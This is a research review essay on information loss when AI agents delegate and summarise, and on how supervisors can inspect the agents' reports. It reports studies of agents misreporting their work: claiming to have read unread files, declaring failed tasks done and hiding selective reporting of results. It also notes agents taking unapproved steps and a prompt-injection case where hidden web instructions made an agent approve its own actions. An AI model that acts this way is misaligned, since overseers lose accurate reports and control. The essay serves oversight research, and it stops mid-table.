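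Neither team varied these features one at a time, so this explanation is an inference from two quite different experiments. It would also fit Anthropic's 90.2% result, since the single agent failed at the search for board members, which was easy to divide into briefs.

The bicycle maker's comparison can be split between workers as neatly as the financial tasks, but each price comes from only one worker, as each release year did, so the lead agent has no other figure to check supplier C's $62 against. A second worker told to price an order of 400 frames from the top-ranked supplier would provide one.

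### Right answers with their history missing

Accuracy scores, such as those in *Lost in Delegation*, detect a hand-off loss only if it makes the answer wrong, which is a loss of accuracy. They miss a loss of visibility, which leaves the answer right but hides how the agents reached it. Suppose the worker on supplier B cannot open the supplier's price list, finds a price of $71 on a reseller's site and reports "$71". If $71 is also the supplier's price, the table is correct, but neither the lead agent nor the manager learns that nobody saw the price list.

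The figures on refused page visits probably include many such cases. With forced delegation, agents correctly answered 54% of the questions on which a page had refused access. Stojanovska and colleagues don't report how many of those workers mentioned the refusal, and mentioning it didn't affect the score. If the worker on *The Calamity Club* had guessed 2026, its answer would have counted as correct, and the lead agent could not have distinguished it from one taken from the publisher's website.

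An error can also be easy to see. Anyone who knew the request was about novels would have noticed the mistake on reading GPT-5's brief, which was about a song by Lord Huron.

Lost accuracy and lost visibility need different remedies. To protect accuracy, the system has to give the lead agent the missing detail before the agent writes its answer. The system can restore visibility later if it keeps the worker's record. *Context Cartography* (Wu and Gartner, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes summaries whose originals remain in storage from summaries that replace the originals. Stojanovska and colleagues could reconstruct the errors in their experiment because they had the workers' records, which the lead agents never saw. They point out that sending those records to the lead agent would defeat the purpose of keeping its context short.

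A loss of visibility may also lead to errors later. The two-year-old price for supplier E might still be right on the day of the report. But if the manager reuses the table in six months and it doesn't include the date of the price list, they can't tell from the table that they should check that price first.

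## Does the loss grow when summaries are summarised again?

The supervisor of an orchestrator–worker system reads a summary of summaries, because the lead agent writes the final report from the worker reports. Each extra layer of agents would add another summary. Information theory shows that a later summary cannot restore what an earlier one left out unless its writer has another source. Researchers have had to measure how much more each new summary loses, because the theory does not predict the amount.

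### What a second summary cannot restore

The data-processing inequality, which Tran and Kiela applied to a single message, also covers a summary of a summary. Let R be a worker's full record, S₁ the worker's report and S₂ the lead agent's summary of that report. If the lead agent writes S₂ from S₁ alone, then

I(R; S₂) ≤ I(R; S₁)

where I(R; S₁) is the information that S₁ holds about R. A summary made only from another summary cannot hold more information about the original record than that other summary does. For a third summary written from the second, the chain continues: I(R; S₃) ≤ I(R; S₂) ≤ I(R; S₁).

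In the bicycle maker's case, S₁ is "$62, six weeks". The lead agent might guess that supplier C has a minimum order, since many suppliers do. But it would make the same guess from S₁ whether or not C had one, so the guess adds no information about C's price list.

The inequality holds only if R can influence S₂ solely through S₁. If the lead agent reads R as well as S₁, this condition fails. The upper limit on I(R; S₂) then rises to H(R), the total information in the record, and the lead agent can restore the footnote.

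*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) measured how much access to the original text can matter. A model read a long document in pieces, periodically shortening its memory, and was later asked about twelve facts from it. It recalled between 33% and 56% of them when each summary overwrote the old memory, and about 95% when it kept the original pieces in an archive and looked up the relevant one for each question. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so current models would probably write better summaries.

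The two sides of the inequality are equal when a lead agent copies a worker's report word for word, and nothing is lost however many layers do the same. A fixed length limit makes lossless reporting impossible once there is too much information to fit. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tosses coins and must remember every result. Each toss adds one bit that earlier tosses don't predict, so a summary of fixed length must eventually omit some results.

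### The arithmetic of several layers

Suppose a record contains 100 relevant facts and each layer keeps 80% of the facts it receives. The first summary contains 80 facts, the second 64 and the third about 51 (0.8³ = 0.512). If the writer of the third summary could work from the record instead, that summary would contain 80.

Real losses are not independent, partly because some facts are easier to drop than others. Suppose instead that 50 of the facts are headline figures, which every layer keeps, and 50 are qualifications such as footnotes and dates, which each layer keeps 60% of the time. The first summary still contains 80 facts, but the later ones differ:

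| Number of summaries | Every fact has an 80% chance | Mixed facts, overall | Mixed facts, qualifications only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 64% | 68% | 36% |
| 3 | 51% | 61% | 22% |

More of the mixed record survives than the simple calculation predicts, but most of its qualifications are lost. For the bicycle maker, these include supplier C's minimum order and the age of supplier E's price list.

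Summaries also drop related facts together, as Rong He (2026) points out in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*. If the lead agent cuts supplier E from its table, the price, the delivery time and the date of the price list are lost with it. But a fact that two workers report has two chances of being kept.

In an experiment by Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, most of the loss came from the first summary. They repeatedly compacted ten simulated conversations about software projects, each time cutting the text to about a sixth of its length and adding some 60,000 tokens of new conversation. They then asked a model questions about the original conversation. It answered 90.1% correctly with the whole conversation in view, 43.2% after one compaction, 36.8% after three, and 11.8% with no conversation at all. The simple calculation, which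 assumes that every compaction removes the same share of the remaining knowledge as the first, would give a score of about 17% after three.

Most of the loss therefore came at the first compaction, and later ones removed relatively little of what remained. The exact figures depend on a small model (7 billion parameters) that had to find old facts among a lot of new text. Dennis and colleagues were also arguing for a rival method, which trains the model on its past conversations.

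### Eight lives and a 300-character note

Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated what is lost by summarising once from what is lost by summarising repeatedly. The agents played 56 small text games, called worlds, whose rules they had to discover. In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, but doesn't explain what they do. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the player has made one further move first. Each attempt at a world, called a "life", ends when the player runs out of moves, triggers a rule that stops play or reaches the goal. A life earns up to five marks for progress.

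Every life in a world has the same rules but a different starting situation, so a statement of the rules helps the next player a great deal, while a list of winning moves doesn't help at all. Each world comes with a designer's note that states the rules in at most 300 characters. With that note, the weakest model in the main comparison reached the goal in 95.8% of lives, against 0.6% without it, so 300 characters are enough to hold everything a player needs.

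Liu compared six conditions:

- **Solo:** an agent plays one life with no information.
- **Oracle:** an agent plays one life with the designer's note.
- **Memory:** one agent plays eight lives and keeps its whole history.
- **Relay:** eight agents play one life each. Each receives a 300-character note from its predecessor, then writes the next note from that note and its own life.
- **Compaction relay:** as in the relay, each agent plays from a 300-character note, but when it writes the next one it can also read the full record of every earlier life.
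- **Record relay:** each new agent receives the full record of the earlier lives instead of a note.

The scores below are average marks. Those for relay and memory cover lives five to eight, when the agents had had time to learn.

| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Share of learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
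| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

The last column divides the gap between memory and relay by the gap between memory and solo. The notes did not pass on between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its own history. For four of the six models, the eighth agent in the relay did about as well as the memory agent in its fourth life. For the other two, it did about as well as the memory agent in its third life or earlier.

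The remaining conditions locate the loss, because each differs from the next in one respect:

memory − relay = (memory − record relay) + (record relay − compaction relay) + (compaction relay − relay)

The terms on the right are the cost of changing the agent, of compressing once and of compressing repeatedly. Liu ran all four conditions with three models, each on the ten worlds where its loss was largest:

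| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total loss in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

A new agent given the full record did about as well as the original agent, and slightly better with Astra. Writing each note from the full record recovered 70% of the loss for Sol and 82% for Astra, without making the notes any longer. For Terra, the weakest of the three, it recovered only 40%.

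These percentages may be somewhat too high. Liu picked worlds where the relay had fallen furthest behind, and part of that gap was probably bad luck that new chains would not have repeated. Across all 56 worlds, Liu found that full-record notes regained 0.39 of the 0.64 marks Sol had lost, or about 61%.

### What the notes were missing

Changing the instructions for writing the notes hardly helped. On its ten worst worlds, Sol scored 1.65 in the ordinary relay and 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one. It scored 1.57 with a structured ledger of what the agent had confirmed, ruled out and left open. In a test with 1,500-character notes, Liu told the writer to mark which rules it had verified and record what it could not explain. Sol then scored 3.49, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary note of that length.

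Sol's score rose with longer notes, from 1.65 at 300 characters to 2.48 at 600 and 3.83 at 1,500, then levelled off. Liu attributes the rise to longer notes having room for raw observations as well as conclusions. A 300-character note written from the full record scored 3.47, nearly as much as an ordinary 1,500-character note.

In the relay, the share of rules that Sol's notes stated correctly rose from 30% after the first life to 50% by the fifth, and stayed there. When one note stated a rule correctly, the next did so 89% of the time, but when a note lacked a rule, the next supplied it only 14% of the time. Agents were good at passing on conclusions but bad at reaching new ones, because each could add only what it had learned in a single life.

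A player can find some rules only by comparing several lives. An agent that sees a lamp blink once may not realise it matters and leave it out of the note, so the next agent, which may see a different lamp blink, cannot compare the two. Sol lost 0.03 marks on worlds that its memory agent solved within two lives, compared with 1.01 on those it solved after the fourth life or never.

### From a chain of successors to a hierarchy

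Liu tested a relay in which each agent took over the same job from the one before it and gained some experience of its own. The study did not test a management hierarchy, in which workers do different parts of a job at the same time and a lead agent combines reports on work it has not done.

A similar loss could still occur. Suppose the workers on suppliers A, B and D each find one late delivery in March and leave it out of their reports as a minor incident. All three shipments came through the same port, which is about to close again, but the lead agent cannot discover this from reports that mention no delays. A layer of managers between the workers and the lead agent would have the same difficulty.

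Liu's result applies here only if the agents above the workers write from reports alone, and those reports are short enough to exclude observations that seem unimportant. The supervisor's decision must also depend on a pattern that no single worker can see. If each worker can recognise everything important in its own part, as when compiling a list of board members, Liu's results give less reason to expect a loss.

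The remedy also requires that the writer can make good use of the record. Eight lives of a text game fit in one context window, but the two billion tokens produced by Anthropic's thousand agents do not, so an agent would have to search that record instead of reading it. An agent can also make mistakes with a complete record that does fit. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form and asked it to look up single entries. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and got all 25 right only when it was allowed eight times as many tokens for reasoning.

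### Summaries within a single agent's work

A system with one layer of workers can produce more than two summaries in a row. A worker that compacts its history twice before reporting has already summarised a summary. Its report to the lead agent is then the third summary, and the final report is the fourth.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents on programming and research tasks that took hours. One benchmark told agents to rebuild a program under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appeared only in the opening message, so after a compaction the agent knew them only if its summary repeated them. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary instructions explicitly asked for constraints.

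Part of this rise may come from the mix of models, since a model that compacts more often produces more of the later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The missing rules don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

Task scores mostly stayed the same however often the agents compacted, though GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one benchmark when it compacted more often. The agents could reread their programs on disk, but had no file containing the rules. In 44 real programming sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 6% of the users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A supervisor who judged these agents by the finished program could easily miss that they had lost an instruction about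 how to work or what to leave alone.

Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where to find it. This did not improve task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse. In Liu's compaction relay, the writer was given the record directly, so it did not have to decide whether to open a file.

Interrupted work gives a clearer view of what a record is worth to a successor. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, stopped a coding agent partway through 75 tasks, at 181 points in all, and had another agent take over. Every successor received the unfinished code. Some also received the first agent's full log, a summary of it, or notes with fixed headings. The results when both agents ran on the same Qwen model were:

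| What the successor received | Tasks solved | Median actions and tool results | Total prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
| Code and full log | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
| Code and summary | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| Code and structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |

With only the code, the next agent had to rediscover what the first had tried and tested. The log and both kinds of notes saved most of that work but had a smaller effect on whether the task was solved. As in Liu's experiment, fixed headings gave little advantage over ordinary prose. Another model, Devstral, benefited more from the full log. It solved 49.2% of tasks with the log, 43.6% with a summary and 34.3% with the code alone. KC and Budathoki tested only one hand-off per task, so their results do not show whether the loss grows over several hand-offs.

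### Uncertainty absorption

James March and Herbert Simon described a similar problem in *Organizations* (1958). They used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The recipient can disbelieve the conclusion but can rarely check it. They argued that this gives considerable influence to the people in direct contact with the facts.

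If the worker on supplier D finds two late deliveries in forty and reports only "reliable", its report leaves out both the evidence and the uncertainty. A manager agent above it might then report that four of the five suppliers are reliable. A reader of that second report can't tell how many deliveries the judgement covers, or whether the workers meant the same thing by "reliable".

Conclusions can also be useless even when every agent reports them accurately. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Each correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, given what it knows. Exchanging these estimates doesn't tell them whether the connectors match, but exchanging the connectors' names does. In an experiment with more complicated orders, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60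 cases, and passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. In another task, where agents read separate sensors with independent errors, the exact answer could be calculated from their probabilities alone.

The bicycle maker has a connector-type problem, because the 400-frame limit and supplier C's 1,000-frame minimum each look harmless until someone compares them.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History*, a 2026 paper on compaction, proposes that a model check each entry in a new summary and remove those that contain only plans, decisions or interpretations, so that the summary keeps more evidence and fewer conclusions. An entry can stay if its information came from a tool's output or from the previous summary. The check can therefore prevent an agent's guess from later being treated as a fact, but it does not restore a fact that the previous summary omitted.

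### Loss of control across levels

Oliver Williamson, an economist, turned the effect of repeated losses into a model of the firm in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people copied a drawing of an owl from one another until it became a cat. In the model, every manager supervises s people, and the firm has n levels. The bottom level therefore has sⁿ⁻¹ workers. At each level, only a fraction α of the work serves the aims of the level above, so the workers' effective output is proportional to

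(αs)ⁿ⁻¹

With s = 5, α = 0.9 and four levels, the firm has 125 workers at the bottom, but they do only as much as about 91 fully directed workers would (0.9³ = 0.73). Adding a fifth level gives the firm 625 workers, who do as much as about 410 fully directed ones. Each worker contributes less than before, and the firm has to pay more managers. Williamson concluded that loss of control can limit how large a firm should become.

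Williamson's α covers instructions that change on the way down and managers who pursue their own interests, as well as forgotten facts. Williamson also treats α as the same at every level, a weakness the model shares with the 80% calculation.

Rong He offers a comparable model for AI agents, with estimates from real logs. If workers make N findings and the reports pass through k rounds of summarising, the expected number that reach the top is

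Cᵏ μᵏ⁻¹ N⁰·⁶⁶

where C is the chance that a single finding survives one summary and μ the chance that a worker understands its brief. The exponent of 0.66 reflects crowding: the more findings an agent has, the smaller the share it uses. With He's estimates of 0.571 for C and 0.939 for μ, a system with two rounds of summarising delivers 54% as many findings as a single agent that reads everything itself. Three rounds deliver 29% and four 15%.

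These percentages are much less certain than they look. He estimated C from searches that returned a single result, by counting how often the agent mentioned that result in its next turn. An agent has no reason to mention a useless result, so the 43% that went unmentioned were not all lost in the hand-off. A worker's report is also a different kind of text from a search result, and the model treats each finding's survival as independent of the others'.

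Under the same model, some loss can be worth accepting, because extra layers protect the lead agent's context from workers' errors and, on large jobs, can cost less than one agent with a very long history. Weighing findings against errors, He puts the best number of layers at two or three for typical sessions, rising very slowly with the size of the task.

In the 7,244 Claude Code and OpenAI Codex sessions that He examined, no worker started workers of its own, and only 7.8% of sessions used workers at all. But compaction was common. Across 4,892 compactions, the replacement text was typically 15% as long as the original context.

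## What does the final report fail to tell the person?

An item can be missing or wrong in a final report for three reasons, all of which could affect the bicycle maker's table. The lead agent never received the footnote about supplier C's minimum order. It received the date of supplier E's price list but left it out of the table. It could also misstate something it received, for instance by changing a worker's "probably reliable" for supplier D to "reliable".

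These problems have different remedies. Better instructions for writing the table could have kept supplier E's date but could not have supplied the footnote. Comparing the table with the worker reports would have exposed the change to supplier D's rating. The manager can't tell from the table which of these problems occurred, if any. To find out, a researcher needs the worker reports as well as the final report, but many studies compare the final report only with the record of the whole run or with the sources it cites.

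### What agents have left out

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations between software developers and coding agents, records a case in which an agent's final report left out uncertainty that the agent had received with a finding. An app was playing no sound, and a delegated assessment suggested that one audio component might not be receiving any data. No test had isolated the component, but the final report told the developer that it "doesn't carry audio data", as if that were the established cause.

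Agents also leave out failed attempts. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in October 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 overstated their results when they wrote up their own research. The task was to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 2%. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes one way such overstatement arises, taken from a 2026 case study called InnovationEval. Agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this selection in passing or not at all, though their transcripts show they knew about it. Once the researchers removed the selection that the task didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained. An agent can make this omission without a hand-off, when it reports experiments it ran itself.

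The nearest case to a lead agent hiding a disagreement between its workers involves automatic reviewers instead. In a July 2026 study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to six days on questions taken from unpublished research papers, and used several automatic reviewers to judge their drafts. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. Human experts rejected both of the agents' papers. The study's own write-up, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, stresses that it covers only two cases. None of the eleven kinds of false or unsupported claim that Yang and colleagues list covers hidden disagreement between workers.

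Choices that agents make without asking the user are better documented. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had agents review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and explain how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, even though the files fitted in every model's context window. Skipping a file can be reasonable, but the user needs to know about it. The agents disclosed the gap in only 19.6% of the incomplete reviews, didn't mention it in 27.5%, and claimed to have read everything in 52.8%.

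Side effects are harder to find in published cases. In one of Yang and colleagues' conversations, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a program. The agent's work passed 225 tests, but the agent pushed it to a new branch in the wrong repository and reported "Done". The agent discovered where its work had gone only after the developer questioned the report because the pull request still showed conflicts. Side effects can be more serious when an agent has wider access. Magentic-One's agents, for example, tried to reset a password, but nobody compared those agents' logs with their final answers.

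### How often agents misdescribe their work

Yang and colleagues also compared 435 work reports from randomly chosen programming sessions with records of what the agent had done before writing each report. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of the reports, and three or more in 13.1%. These figures are for coding agents in general, not lead agents in particular.

Such claims are easy to believe because the agents had often done real work. In one session, an agent pushed a fix and told the user that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved.

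Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in research papers written by AI agents. They checked 256 numbers from 18 papers against the files that the agents had produced. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in those files, but they came from a different experiment, measure or run, as if the bicycle maker's table listed supplier B's price as supplier A's. A check that only searches the files for each number accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also examines whether the text around a number points to the right result. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it could certify only about a quarter of all the numbers it examined, and most of the rest were correct.

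In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of workers by requiring some agents to use them and forbidding others to. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to read every file. When they still missed some, they misled the user in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, either by not mentioning the gap or by making a false claim. For the Claude models this rate was higher with workers than without, and for the GPT models it was close to 100% either way. The comparison is slightly biased against delegation, because workers turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, and the reviews that stayed incomplete may have been the hardest.

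A lead agent can also repeat a worker's false claim without intending to deceive. Smyth and colleagues compared the final report with everything the lead agent and its workers had read. By this measure, a lead agent overclaims if it repeats a worker's claim to have read forty files when the worker read thirty. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

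These false claims matter because the agents that made them missed more defects. The files contained planted defects, such as a security flaw. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but they had warned their users.

### Do the cited sources support the report?

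A reader can check a research report by following its citations, and several studies have done this on a large scale. These studies mostly test commercial products as a whole, so their results don't show which agent made an error or whether the product used workers.

*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) gave research systems 100 doctoral-level tasks and tested whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the share of citations that passed ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. The same paper reports that the best system scored 65% for citation quality on DRACO, a 2026 benchmark based on real requests to the search company Perplexity.

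*ReportBench* (2025) gives examples of citation errors. OpenAI's Deep Research described a real paper accurately but credited it to a researcher, Kulkarni, who was not among its authors. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a web address that didn't exist. A reader would notice a dead link at once, but such links may have become less common. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that they consistently gave working links to relevant pages. They did worst at citing pages that supported their claims, and got worse at this when they searched more. A reader who opens such a link and sees a page on the right subject may not check whether it supports the claim.

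*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, three open-source systems that have a lead agent and workers. It counted a sentence that needs a citation and has none as a failure, which is stricter than *DeepResearch Bench*, where only the citations present in a report are judged.

| Test | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepResearch Bench*, share of citations that support the claim | OpenAI Deep Research | 78% |
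| | Claude with web search | 94% |
| DRACO, score for citation quality | Best system | 65% |
| Hirsch and colleagues, share of sentences with adequate citations | AI-Q | 58.7% |
| | MS-Agent | 28.5% |
| | TrajectoryKit | 7.1% |

The three tests measure different things, so the table doesn't show that citations got worse between 2025 and 2026. TrajectoryKit ran on a small model with 20 billion parameters, and its lead agent repeatedly attached invented statistics to sources that didn't contain them.

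### Tracing an error to an agent

Hirsch and colleagues could also say which agent had introduced an error, because they compared each agent's text with what that agent had received. For a faulty sentence in the final report, they proceed as follows:

1. Look for passages in the lead agent's inputs that support the sentence. If there are none, or they support only part of it, the lead agent made something up.
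2. If the support is there but has no citation, the lead agent relied on unsourced material.
3. If the supporting passages have citations, check that the lead agent carried them over.
4. If the lead agent passes every test, move to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and start again.

The search ends at an error or at an original web page. In AI-Q, it traced 84.7% of the errors to the lead agent. About 30% of the lead agent's errors were invented claims, and the rest were faulty citations. The workers made mistakes more often, in 70.8% of the sentences sampled from their notes, compared with 30.9% for the lead agent. Many of the workers' mistakes presumably never reached the final report. The search also checks the lead agent before the workers and stops at the first error, so if a worker invents a claim and the lead agent then loses the citation, the search attributes the error only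 to the lead agent.

A language model made all these judgements. It agreed with human annotators 76% of the time on a sample of 50 sentences, so the percentages are approximate.

As one repair, Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's lead agent extracts from the sources instead of its workers' notes. The share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of questions, and the share of citations that were correct rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The standard errors were about four points, so the first gain could be due to chance. Telling the lead agent not to use information without a citation worked about equally well.

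This method, like the citation agent in Claude's Research feature, starts from what is in the report, so it can't detect omissions such as supplier C's footnote. A researcher has to compare a worker's record with its report to find those, as in *Lost in Delegation*.

Smyth and colleagues come closest to measuring what an agent receives and then leaves out, using planted defects. When every line needed to recognise a defect had appeared in the results of an agent's tools, the final report mentioned the defect 83.2% of the time. The other 16.8% may include defects that an agent working alone failed to recognise, and defects in a team's work where a worker read the lines but told the lead agent nothing about them. Separating these cases would require comparing the worker reports with the final report, item by item.

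### What users notice

Users' accounts cover failures that benchmarks may miss. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, even if the result was good. They drew up a first list of failures from 120 such posts, 15 per community. They then had a language model search progressively larger samples for kinds of failure missing from the list, and reviewed its suggestions by hand. This added six categories, for a total of 23.

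A second model-based search found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. Three categories bear directly on what a supervisor learns and controls:

| Failure | Number | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreports what it did | 679 | 10.3% |
| The agent takes a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| The agent delegates more than the user authorised | 42 | 0.6% |

These shares reflect what people post about, and Mittal and colleagues warn against reading them as rates. People don't post about an unauthorised worker they haven't noticed. Most of the posts also come from communities interested in programming.

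The researchers also surveyed 73 people who regularly delegate tasks to agents. 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research, and two-thirds were between 25 and 34. Each participant read about five of the failures, with a short example of each, and said whether they had experienced it. Only 14 to 17 people judged any one failure, so the results are rough. The share who had experienced a failure ranged from 1 in 14 for leaked information to 15 in 17 for an agent that gives in to the user against the evidence. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many participants had experienced it.

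The participants tended to rate the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. All three categories in the table were among those they rated both serious and hard to notice. Some of these ratings came from people who had only imagined the failure, and those who had experienced one usually rated it less serious and easier to notice. But people can't report a failure they never noticed, so the survey may make failures look easier to notice than they are.

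Memory is another limit. Before seeing any examples, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had encountered it, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

### What people do with a report

Mittal and colleagues asked participants how they had responded, or would respond, to a failure. The most common long-term change, at 36% of answers, was giving the agent different instructions. After an inaccurate report, people were more inclined to check the agent's work by hand. One participant now reviews every change to the code "rather than trusting the agent's summary". These habits are self-reported, and the survey did not measure how often people check.

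Dealing with a faulty report can take a while once a user has found the problem. Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases from the faulty report to the last step in dealing with it. The median case took three more messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of the agent's time, and the average agent time was 12.7 minutes. These figures exclude the time the user spent reading, thinking and testing. Every case began with a user challenging the agent, so the cases can't show how many false claims went unchallenged.

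A longer report would not necessarily help, because the reader would have more to check. In *DeepResearch Bench*, reports from Gemini 2.5 Pro contained an average of 111 citations that supported their claims. A reader who spent one minute on each would need almost two hours to check them all. If only one fact matters and the reader has time to check five at random, the chance of checking that fact is one in two in a report with ten facts and one in twenty in a report with a hundred.

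Caveats can also bury the important point. Of the two experts who rejected the two AI-written papers, one found the prose "dense and heavily hedged", often to the point of obscuring what the agent had done. The other could not quickly separate what was important from the noise. This is a small sample, but it suggests that a lead agent told to include every doubt might produce a report that is complete but of little use.

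However, many of the disclosures that agents omit are short. An agent that has skipped ten of forty files can report this in one sentence. Even without seeing the footnote, the bicycle maker's lead agent could have written "Prices not confirmed for 400 frames" under the table. It had information that the warehouse holds 400 frames and that no worker had requested the price of an order that size.

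## Which interfaces let a person look beneath the summary?

The bicycle maker's manager can read the final report in a few minutes, but reading the 375,000 words behind it would take about 25 hours at 250 words a minute. Several research groups have designed interfaces that open with a summary and let the person expand the parts that matter, or that stop the agents before a risky step. The groups have tested only some of these designs on people. In one controlled test, the new interface made participants faster and more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers.

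### The effort of supervising many agents

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) uses notation from computer science to describe how an operator's effort changes with the number of robots, n. If the robots work independently and each needs the same attention, the effort is O(n), meaning it grows in proportion to n. If the operator can draw a search area on a map and leave the robots to coordinate among themselves, the effort is O(1), meaning it stays the same however many robots there are. The effort grows faster than O(n) when the operator has to coordinate robots that depend on one another, for example to push a box together.

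*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025), which presents a design for supervising teams of AI agents, uses this argument to justify placing a lead agent between the person and the workers. It cites the robot survey for the claim that directly coordinating k groups takes effort of at least O(k). The survey is less definite, putting the effort of commanding separate parts of a swarm between O(1) and O(n), "or potentially worse", and its curves are conceptual illustrations rather than measurements.

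A lead agent lets a manager start five workers or a thousand with one request, but the amount the manager has to read to check the work still grows with the number of workers.

A summary is sometimes all an operator needs. In a foraging experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, operators who saw only the swarm's average position and direction did about as well as those who saw every robot's position. An average is enough when no single robot matters much, but in the supplier comparison, one footnote that one worker read changes the ranking.

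### A person on the Magentic-UI team

Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype that Microsoft built from Magentic-One in 2025. Its Orchestrator can assign steps to the user as well as to agents such as WebSurfer.

Before work begins, the Orchestrator shows the person its plan and waits for them to accept or edit it. If the request seems unclear, it asks a question first. The bicycle maker's manager might see "Find each supplier's price per frame" and add "for an order of 400". That correction would take a few seconds and would reach the agents before they had read anything. As with Magentic-One's plans, the agents could still depart from it.

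Once the agents start, the person can watch the browser live, pause the run, type a correction, or take over the mouse and then hand control back. The Orchestrator can also interrupt the person, but it is instructed to try the other agents first.

Risky actions need a person's approval, which the Magentic-One paper recommended after its agents tried to email textbook authors. Developers label each type of action in advance. For example, uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might be harmless or might place an order, so a language model judges each case. Microsoft tried 24 attacks on the system, such as fake update notices and web pages with hidden instructions, and none succeeded with the default safeguards on. With the safeguards off, hidden instructions led the agent to log in to its own control screen and approve its own actions.

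When the run ends, the person gets an answer with the steps collapsed beneath it. Expanding a step shows the actions and screenshots, and the person can ask follow-up questions. The system can also turn the record, including the person's corrections, into a saved plan for similar tasks, so the manager's "for an order of 400" could carry over to next year's comparison. Microsoft's user study did not cover saved plans.

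### Simulated users and real ones

*Magentic-UI* measures the value of human help by having language models simulate the user on 162 questions from the GAIA benchmark. The agents ran on GPT-4o.

| User | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
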